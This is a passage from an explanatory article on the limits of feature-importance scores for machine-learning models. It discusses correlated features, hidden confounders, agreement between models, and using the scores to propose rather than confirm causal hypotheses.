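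The explanations were often accurate on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main cause of errors, while curvature and interactions mattered little in practice. Models with nearly the same accuracy could also give very different explanations. When the explanations from such models agreed, they were more likely to match the truth, especially in how they ranked the features.

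Agreement between models is a useful check for this kind of error, but it can't detect a hidden confounder. In the simulations, the outcome depended only on the measured features and random noise. In the advertising example, need is hidden, and every accurate model of sales would give advertising nearly the same score, which would be misleading about advertising's effect.

### Can the scores suggest what to test?

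Wang, Ragodos and colleagues oppose using scores to confirm hypotheses about the world but accept using them to propose hypotheses. Zhao and Hastie take the same view of partial dependence plots. Proposing hypotheses this way is reasonable, because a false lead wastes only the time and money spent testing it. How useful the scores are for this depends on how often the highest-scoring features turn out to be causes.

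In the retention simulation, the three features with the highest overall scores were discount, ad spend and bugs reported. A company that tested these first would find that ad spend and bugs reported had no effect, but it would at least learn that discounts help, the opposite of what their scores suggested. Dillon and colleagues built these problems into the simulation, so it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

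The scores did better in the leukaemia experiment by Chen and colleagues, where conditional scores helped to find the genes behind a simulated drug response. That simulation had no hidden variable affecting both the genes and the response, and a laboratory can alter the suggested genes directly. Scores are less useful for generating hypotheses when hidden confounding is likely or tests are expensive. They can also miss causes. A researcher who tested only high-scoring features would never test the hospital's drug, because its score is zero.

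Testing a hypothesis also requires a different kind of evidence from what suggested it. If the company in the advertising example computed scores for new regions, a region with A = 2 would again score 1.0, and the hypothesis would appear confirmed. If the company instead set each region's advertising level at random, advertising would no longer depend on need, and the company would find that advertising had no effect on sales.
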